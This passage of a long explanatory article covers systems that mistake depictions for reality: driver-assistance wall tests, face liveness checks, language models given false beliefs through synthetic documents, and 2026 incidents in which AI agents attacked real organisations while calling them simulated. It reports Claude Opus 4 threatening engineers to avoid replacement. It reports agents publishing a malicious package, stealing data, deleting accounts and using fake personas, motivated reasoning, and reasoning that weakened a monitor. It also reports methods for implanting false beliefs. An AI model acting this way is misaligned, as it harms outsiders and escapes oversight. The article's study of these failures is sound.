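Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot and not Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced software. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* also mentions accusations that the lidar's maker had paid him. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD in two vehicles. InsideEVs reports that his Model Y never detected the wall in time, so he had to brake on every run. Carscoops adds that the car detected the wall only from inches away, possibly through its parking sensors. His Cybertruck, with newer hardware and software, stopped by itself on both runs, but MotorBiscuit points out that these took place in the evening.

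| Vehicle | Driving system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model Y (Rober) | Autopilot | Hit the wall |
| Lexus (Rober) | Lidar-based system | Stopped |
| Tesla Model Y (Paul) | FSD 12.5.4.2, older computer | Driver braked on every run |
| Tesla Cybertruck (Paul) | FSD 13.2.8, newer computer | Stopped on both runs |

These demonstrations were not controlled experiments. The cameras, computer, software and light all differed between Paul's two vehicles, so any of them might explain why the Cybertruck stopped. A shadow or a change in brightness at the edge of the wall could have been enough. Two stops are also weak evidence of reliability, since a car that stops half the time would stop twice in a row a quarter of the time. The Model Y results are somewhat firmer, because two people got the same failure with different walls and different software. Neither demonstration shows how much lidar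 itself helps, because that would require testing the same car and software with the lidar on and off.

### The face on the bus

The best-known error of this kind happened in the Chinese city of Ningbo in November 2018. A camera system that identified jaywalkers by their faces reported Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the appliance maker Gree Electric, for crossing on a red light. The camera had detected her face in an advert on the side of a bus, Tang (2018) reported for Caixin Global. The system put her name and government ID number on a public screen, although it got her surname wrong, according to Engadget (2018). The police deleted the violation and said they had upgraded the system, but did not clearly explain what they had changed.

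This is a single anecdote, so it gives no error rate. But it shows unusually clearly that recognizing a face is different from telling whether the person is physically there, because the software matched the face to the right person. More accurate face recognition would, if anything, have made the mistake more likely. The rule for detecting jaywalking probably contributed too, because the camera looks for faces on the crossing while pedestrians have a red light, which is when buses drive across it.

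Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* cited the mistake as a reason to question the system's liveness detection, software that checks whether a face belongs to a person in front of the camera.

### Liveness checks

Face recognition has the most developed defences against depictions, mainly because someone could otherwise use a photograph of another person's face to open a bank account or a border gate. *Ghost Attack* (2026) compares face recognition with driver assistance, since both kinds of system can lose the depth information that would expose a flat image.

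In some checks, a phone measures the depth of a face with an extra sensor, or lights it with near-infrared or coloured flashes and records the reflection. Other checks require the user to blink or turn their head, which a still photograph cannot do. Passive checks use only the image or video, and rely on signs such as the texture of paper or the edge of a tablet. Each check produces a score, and the system rejects the face if the score passes a threshold.

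Two error rates describe the outcome:

APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

BPCER = genuine faces rejected as attacks / all genuine faces

APCER is the attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER is the bona fide presentation classification error rate. A stricter threshold lowers APCER but raises BPCER, so neither figure means much alone. At a border gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day, a BPCER of 1% means that 100 of them are sent to an officer.

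*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the largest of the tests described here, run for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ngan and colleagues applied 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers to about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks, and kept some of the attack types secret. The table gives the best result by any algorithm for still images in which one person tries to pass as another.

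| Attack | APCER when BPCER is 1% | BPCER when APCER is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with border and hands visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Hiding the border raised the error rates of every algorithm, some by a large amount. Much of their apparent skill at detecting photographs therefore came from detecting a tablet or a pair of hands. For the best algorithm at the stricter setting, the number of honest travellers stopped would rise from 1 to 60 in every 10,000. That is still a good result, and it shows that some algorithms can use what remains in the picture. But these are the best algorithms for each type of attack, and Ngan and colleagues found notable ability in only a small share of the algorithms.

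Many algorithms did better with video than with a single image, as expected if movement adds evidence. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation. In GhostBusters, too, several specialised networks did better than one.

Attacks unlike any in the training data are a harder problem. A network that has learned to recognise paper and screens may confidently accept a new kind of mask. The 13% and 20% in the bottom row can't show how much performance drops on a new type of attack, because the developers trained on their own data, which may have included the type in that row. Descriptions of all the attacks were public, so developers could have prepared for them. Measuring the drop would require training the same algorithm with and without one type of attack, then testing both versions on that type. General scores for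 detecting unfamiliar inputs are another defence, but they have their own problems.

None of these figures would carry over to a crossing in Ningbo. The test images show one cooperative person, roughly centred and with a neutral expression, whereas a street camera records small faces at odd angles and can't prompt anyone to blink. A street camera does capture more of the surroundings than a border-gate camera, including the whole bus. The police could therefore have discarded every face inside the outline of a vehicle. This would have excluded the advert and the passengers, who shouldn't be flagged either, but also anyone jaywalking in front of a bus.

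## Language models trained on stories and invented documents

A sentence often contains nothing to show whether it is fiction. "The river flooded the town in March" could appear in a novel or a newspaper. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text that include both fiction and news. A model might therefore repeat an invented claim as fact, and researchers can now produce this error deliberately. A model might also behave like the AI characters in its training text, but this is harder to establish.

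### Predicting the next word

Engineers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

so the network does better the more probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Truth doesn't appear in the formula. If a detective in a novel lives on a street that doesn't exist, the correct prediction is the name of that street.

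Scene status affects a language model's training loss, unlike the fight alarm's. A ghost story and a news report continue differently after "the dead man", so the model can lower its loss by using the earlier text to infer what kind of document it is predicting. Like the alarm's, its prediction is an average over scene statuses. A few pages of a novel usually leave only one status likely, but a question to a chatbot has no such pages before it, so more than one may remain likely.

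Suppose 90 training texts give the oven temperature for a cake as 350°F and 10 others, all short stories, give 450°F. A network that distinguished stories from other texts would predict 450 inside such a story and 350 in reply to a cook. A network that had stored only a link between cakes and temperatures would give 450 a probability of 0.1 in both cases. Its loss would be higher than the first network's, so further training would push it towards using the context.

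Now suppose that only the stories mention cakes. Both networks predict 450 in every training text and have the same loss, because the data contains no example of the right answer outside a story. The answer the cook gets then depends on how the network generalises.

### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how deeply they could plant a claim in a model with invented documents. They used 24 false claims of varying plausibility.

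| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and further trained a finished chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on the mixture. This method is called synthetic document finetuning. For comparison, they also tried stating the claim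 in the model's instructions and editing the weights that link one term to another.

Because a model can repeat a claim without absorbing much of it, Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways, including generality and robustness. For generality, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F should apply the claim when it writes code for a smart oven, and even when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. To measure robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

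For the remaining measure, Slocum and colleagues used the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, to separate true statements from false ones about general knowledge, and then applied it to the implanted claims.

Document training did well on all three measures, except with egregious claims. Asserting the claim in the instructions also affected related tasks, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers challenged the claim. Editing the weights did poorly on all three measures. Reasoning longer before answering made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, switched from one version of the facts to the other during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

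The results were inconsistent for egregiously false claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched its activations for any single direction that separated false from true. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers point out that identifying a claim this way doesn't prove the model disbelieved it, since a probe may respond to some quirk of the documents. The documents in this study contained unusually many words that express surprise.

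Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were typically enough for a model to accept a claim. This is a tiny fraction of a full training set, but the documents all agreed, concerned one subject and came at the end of training. A street that appears in a single novel has far less influence. The experiment shows that false documents can mislead a model, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary fiction does.

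### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues next put a warning at the top of every document that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. In another variant, they labeled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

These warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warning and classed the documents as false. Belief was equally strong whether the documents cited well-known institutions, plausible invented ones or none.

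Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may not use their ability to recognise false documents during training, or they may recognise the falsity and absorb the claim anyway. The experiment can't show which is correct. The cake example suggests why recognising a falsehood might not stop a model from absorbing it. Every document that stated the claim also carried the warning, so a network that learned "after this warning, state the claim" would have the same loss as one that learned "state the claim". For an egregious claim, the model's existing knowledge probably favours the first rule.

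The researchers fully prevented the belief only when they trained the model on conversations instead of documents and began each conversation with an instruction to pretend. The instruction described the false world, said that it was false, and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model no longer asserted the claim. Conversations with only a warning still implanted all but the egregious claims. In ordinary documents, the instruction prevented belief in egregious claims and weakened belief in the others on one test.

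Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed a part of the network used for role-play but not the part used for truthful answers. A simpler possibility is that a chat model told to pretend already gives the required answers, so its loss starts low and training changes it little. Comparing the initial training loss in each condition would help distinguish these explanations.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, also found that models learned to treat claims as true even when their training documents flagged them as false. According to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when documents repeated the denial many times or presented the claim as fiction. After training on documents that denied that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 m gold medal, models still predicted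 that he would beat an amateur sprinter by a huge margin. Belief was lower when documents named the real winner, but it still averaged 39.9% across the six claims tested.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that the models' belief in the claims stayed level or grew stronger with model size. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect* inferred that document training works for surprising reasons and so may stop working on future models, but the results so far suggest otherwise.

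Models can learn to let a tag control what they assert, but this seems to take many varied examples. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims and put a tag containing the claim before each document. They also included documents with true claims, and ordinary requests with an empty tag or none. They then put new claims in the tag and asked simple questions about them. Without this training, the model answered as if the claim were its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. They wanted to make models accept false claims, but tags that record where a text came from could also serve as a safeguard.

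### What fiction contributes

Novels supply something that encyclopedias do not, and a developer who removed them from the training data to reduce invented claims would lose it. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, studied this with BERT, a language model that Google researchers built in 2018. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and its original training data combined Wikipedia with about 7,000 novels. Roland and So compared a version trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on both. They did not use a version trained only on novels, because most of what it learned would have been ordinary English grammar.

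The novels significantly affected the text that the model produced, above all its characters. Roland and So conclude that fiction mainly contributes the ability to create plausible people who do not exist. A news archive is a poor source for this, since its names mostly refer to real people. BERT is small by current standards and only fills in blanks, so the effect may not be the same size in chatbots. But later models also learned from a great deal of fiction. Roland and So cite an analysis by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

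Stories can also describe reasons, doubts and feelings that a factual report of the same events would leave out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used invented stories in training for this purpose, with results described below.

### How models represent fictional statements

A model trained on novels needs some way to distinguish their contents from facts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 21 models. It used true statements, false statements, familiar fictional statements (the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean) and statements about newly invented places (Norminsk is in Jamoates).

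The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with the fictional statements relabelled as true. If the retrained probe rejected true statements it had previously accepted, the model's representation of truth was unstable under that change. They repeated the test with the invented statements. In a second version, they skipped the probe and gave the model 100 fictional or invented statements before asking it to label a true statement as true, false or neither.

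Invented statements generally did more damage than familiar fiction, especially in the version with questions, where models often stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had accepted before. This suggests that models represent well-known fiction differently from nonsense absent from their training data. It does not show that they represent fiction as a separate category, because relabelling would also do little damage if fictional statements simply resembled true ones and the boundary hardly had to move.

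Sutradhar and Roger used a more direct test. They gave models prompts of the form "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and recorded the probability that the next word was "real" rather than "fictional". The score was the average for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 0 meant no discrimination and 1 meant perfect discrimination. The original model separated them well. Models trained on thousands of documents about a single false claim lost much of this ability, even for things unrelated to the claim, but did no worse on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained with tags kept most of the ability.

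There is weak evidence of a similar effect in work by Slocum and colleagues. One of the probes that detected implanted claims relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so a model may represent an implanted falsehood somewhat like a supposition. They also found features that track how normal a text seems, but these may reflect the documents' odd style more than their truth.

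### Stories about misbehaving AI

Fiction might affect a model's actions as well as its statements. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in a scenario set at an invented company and gave it information showing that it was about to be replaced. The model sometimes threatened engineers to prevent this. In May 2026, the company said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Euronews, 2026).

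The hypothesis follows from how the models learn. A network trained to predict the next word will tend to continue a text in the way that similar texts usually continue. If a text begins with an AI system about to be shut down, and most texts that begin this way are thrillers, the network will tend to continue it with blackmail or sabotage. Later training teaches the model to answer as a helpful assistant, but it may not cover every situation.

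Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or described intelligent non-human beings in negative terms, about 9% of the main training text. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

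They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

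| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text had almost no preference. The extra documents about bad behaviour moved it even closer to 50% on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. Removing ordinary text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which is better evidence that such text does harm.

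The effect of good examples was much larger and carried over to questions without matching documents. It also persisted after all four models went through the same further training on conversations and on preferences between answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

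Bad examples had a less predictable effect. After the same further training, the model that had learned from them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of initial training, the harm lasted.

These experiments tested the effect of text about AI in general, not fiction alone. The filter removed technical articles along with science fiction, and the added documents included research papers and news reports as well as film plots. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models also only chose between two written options, which is very different from sending a threat, and models of this size could not send one competently.

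### Did stories cause the blackmail?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated for Anthropic why Claude resorted to blackmail in a test. They considered three possible causes: the training meant to make the model harmless might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible, because the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the test the model used tools on its own.

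Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a test scenario when the AI system in it had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it with a typical AI character. The result fits their explanation but doesn't show where the model learned that character. A model could also have learned blackmail from crime novels about people or from news reports.

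They also trained models on invented stories in which an AI system behaves well. None of these stories was written to resemble the blackmail test. In the best reported case, training on a large set of such stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

An intervention can work without reversing the original cause, so this does not show that bad stories caused the problem. In another experiment, the group trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The training used just 3 million tokens and no stories about AI, yet it cut the average rate of harmful actions in three tests, including blackmail, from 22% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and they did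 not train a version without science fiction.

Their argument that reward training was not the cause is also incomplete. They took four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well. Harmful behaviour declined in all four, including the one that had received no special documents. But the group had chosen tasks that target harmlessness. Rewards for completing difficult programming tasks, which the experiment did not include, might have a different effect. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to train two models that differ only in whether their original text included stories about dangerous AI, take both through its full range of reward training, and run the blackmail test before and after.

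Later training on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A popular explanation is that the model takes on the character of a villain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against that explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the bad examples in the original model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of character. If they are right, a model can start to misbehave in many situations without imitating a character from a story.

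Good examples in the original text may offer little protection against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues also gave their models this kind of narrow training, and found that the documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent the misalignment.

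## Agents that take real systems for a simulation

An agent is a language model that can run commands through other software and read the results, often over thousands of steps. While a chatbot that has learned a false claim gives wrong answers, an agent can act on the claim. If it treats a live system as a test, it may damage that system. In 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, models from several companies attacked real organisations. Some of these models had described their targets as simulated.

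### Why an agent might expect a simulation

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, with many tasks set on mock websites and invented networks, where mistakes harm nobody. In a September 2026 assessment of attacks by its own models, Anthropic suggested that this training may bias the models towards concluding they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

Bayes' theorem shows how strong such a bias could be. Given some evidence E, the odds that a system is simulated are

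odds(simulated | E) = odds(simulated) × p(E | simulated) / p(E | real)

Suppose 99 in 100 training environments were simulated, and the agent sees evidence that is ten times more likely on a real system than in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, a probability of about 91%. If the agent is working for customers and 99 in 100 of their systems are real, the same evidence should reduce the probability of a simulation to about 0.1%. An agent that still used its training odds would make the same base-rate error as an alarm calibrated on equal numbers of fights and calm scenes.

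Training could also teach an agent that it does not matter whether a system is real. If its score depends only on finishing the task, it loses nothing by ignoring a warning on a mock website. Anthropic found some behaviour of this kind while training Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious of the incidents. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. In one episode it decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible.

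Both ideas are still hypotheses. The model was right that these websites were mock-ups, so the episodes do not show it mistaking a real system for a simulation. Within that group of tasks, the excuse also became rarer during training, falling from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14%, which would be surprising if rewards were steadily teaching the model to use it. A direct test would train two otherwise identical agents on different proportions of simulated and real tasks, but none of the studies described here did this.

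### Four incidents

The attacks on real organisations happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret text, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed three cases found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others of similar severity.

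In all four cases, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In July Anthropic wrote that the prompts had also described the environment as a simulation. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

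Mythos 5 correctly judged its starting environment to be artificial, then carried that judgement over to the real internet. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Early on, it noted that doing this on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it concluded the repository was simulated. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. Mythos 5 took these scanners for scripted actors in the exercise, and when one of the systems leaked its credentials, it used them to enter the company's database.

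An unnamed research model of similar ability lost its target when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. It then reached the real internet and, unlike Mythos 5, tested whether it was real. After about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

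After failing against the machine it was supposed to attack, Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It noted in its reasoning that the company's website was real and had real users, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network. It copied user data and deleted an account. The model attacked this company in four separate runs and did not stop in any of them when it discovered that the target was real.

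The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and broke into a stranger's machine in the meantime. It never described the environment as simulated in its recorded reasoning, but in 87% of the passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

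Only Mythos 5 and the research model misjudged whether the situation was real. The two Opus models misjudged what they were permitted to do. These are separate questions, because a bank may hire people to attack its real servers, and an exercise may put its own scoring machine off limits. Anthropic tested this difference by replaying part of the Opus 4.7 run with small changes. When a domain record showed that the company had existed for years, the model acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. When a banner on the company's system stated that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read data without changing anything. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the figure to zero.

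### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

To test how Mythos 5 had interpreted its evidence, researchers at Anthropic showed each tool output it had received to a separate instance of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs were probably from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning before acting, in a text known as the chain of thought. There it described the evidence as part of the simulation at 72% of actions, did not address the question at 27%, and clearly identified the evidence as real at only three actions, or 1%.

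The 79% and 1% figures are not strictly comparable, because the separate instances answered a direct question while the original model's remarks were unprompted. But this explains little of the gap, since even when the original model gave a judgment, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. A more important difference is that the original model had read that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt signs of a real connection. The separate instances did not have this information.

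That reason should have become weaker as evidence accumulated. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each sign of reality was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would then have made reality the more likely explanation, since 2⁷ is 128. The actual signs were not fully independent, because a good replica would reproduce many of them at once. Even so, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

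The agent became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as the evidence that they did grew. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked it about this possibility. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers just after it settled on its plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. Its answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

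The researchers tested whether the model's stated belief affected its behaviour by resampling, which means editing the transcript and letting the model continue from there. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of these replays, the same as without the added signs. Adding signs of a simulation did not change its actions either.

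An unambiguous statement did change the model's behavior. When told in one added line that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, provided it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues largely because it has already been doing so. All these replays began partway through a long attack, so they measure how hard it is to stop the model once it has started, and are much weaker evidence of how often it would start.

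The model's stated doubts had little influence even when it put a number on them. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. When it had admitted some risk of real harm, this question led it to withdraw the admission 56% of the time and to stop or limit its actions only 7% of the time. Even 5% was too high a risk under the rule for when a car should brake. If attacking a stranger is 100 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the model should stop whenever the probability that the target is real exceeds about 1%.

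The researchers looked for hidden doubts in Mythos 5 with a tool that translates a network's internal activations into short descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions at which the model called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent content, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. The evidence does not establish that the model knew its environment was real and concealed it.

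Whether or not Mythos 5 believed its written reasoning, that reasoning made an automated monitor much less likely to flag its actions. The monitor, built to review transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. The models had believed false information in the prompt, "arguably reasonably". The company cautiously noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped.

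By September Anthropic had changed its view. It attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring in the later account. When the researchers replayed its run from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if the same tendency governs every decision in a run, a model that continues once might never stop, and the researchers do not know which is closer to the truth. Permission to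 give up had a much larger effect. When the instructions allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay that began where its target disappeared.

For Mythos 5, the September explanation fits the experiments better. If a sincere mistake about reality had caused the model's behaviour, evidence that changed its statements should have changed its actions too. The July account was right about what made the harm possible, since Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

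### The attack on a software developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's open-source project and created fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. It referred to the people involved as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether seeing them that way explained the attack.

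Agents on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed wording that misdescribed real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was a real outsider or that the attack could not lead to the flag. In one set of runs the model continued its task in a simulator, and in another the researchers asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

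With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. In Anthropic's experiment, a single clear line had ended the original route completely. That line was in the most recent tool output, whereas the prohibition here was in a long summary that the model then worked from for up to 50 turns. The prohibition's position may explain some of the difference in results.

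Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was based on a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, but many human programmers keep such a file. Some arguments were circular. Models argued that the maintainer must be simulated because a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real outsider, but this assumes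 that the exercise required the attack. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model tested. It also produced more as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs another model judged that the new evidence pointed towards the maintainer being real.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but say their evidence is indirect. Anthropic, which could examine the training itself, gives this idea only limited support. It found milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training, so the rewards do not seem to have increased them. The habit may have come from an earlier stage of training, or training may have failed to remove it.

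The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assigned office work on behalf of employees who had private reasons for avoiding a colleague. The agents often acknowledged evidence against the excuses they gave but still concluded that the excuses were not false.

AISI and Anthropic exchanged findings on the UK incident, so they did not reach their agreement about Mythos 5 fully independently. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, is to review the UK incident and Anthropic's four. The study by Järviniemi and colleagues describes METR's review of the UK incident as still to come and cites no METR findings on Anthropic's incidents.

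### Dates and other clues

Models repeatedly treated the date as a sign that they were in a simulation. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on the systems it reached in the PyPI incident as proof that they were staged. The research model raised the possibility that it was in a "future-dated" replica. In the UK experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues found the same argument in 12% of answers, although Mythos 5 had gone into use in June 2026.

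A model likely treats the current date as a sign of simulation because its training text ends some months before anyone uses it, so the date is later than almost every date in that text. This is not evidence of a simulation, since a real clock in 2026 must show 2026 and a simulated one could show any year. Mythos 5 sometimes also argued that agreement on the date among several independent websites was a sign of a very good simulation. No observation could count against a simulation if both agreement and disagreement were treated as signs of one.

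Other clues really are ambiguous. As Anthropic pointed out in July, designers of exercises commonly add realistic details, so such details are only weak evidence that a target is real. Real networks also contain oddities. The research model noticed that replies seemed too fast for a real connection and that a well-known public data store was missing, and it took both as signs of a replica.

An agent can also mistake a simulation for a real system. In one of AISI's simulated tests, another language model wrote output that appeared to show a genuine security certificate for GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Mythos 5 reasoned that no exercise could include such a certificate and concluded that it had reached the real GitHub. An agent learns about its surroundings only through its tools, so a simulator that controls all of them can fake any clue.

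### Measuring simulation awareness

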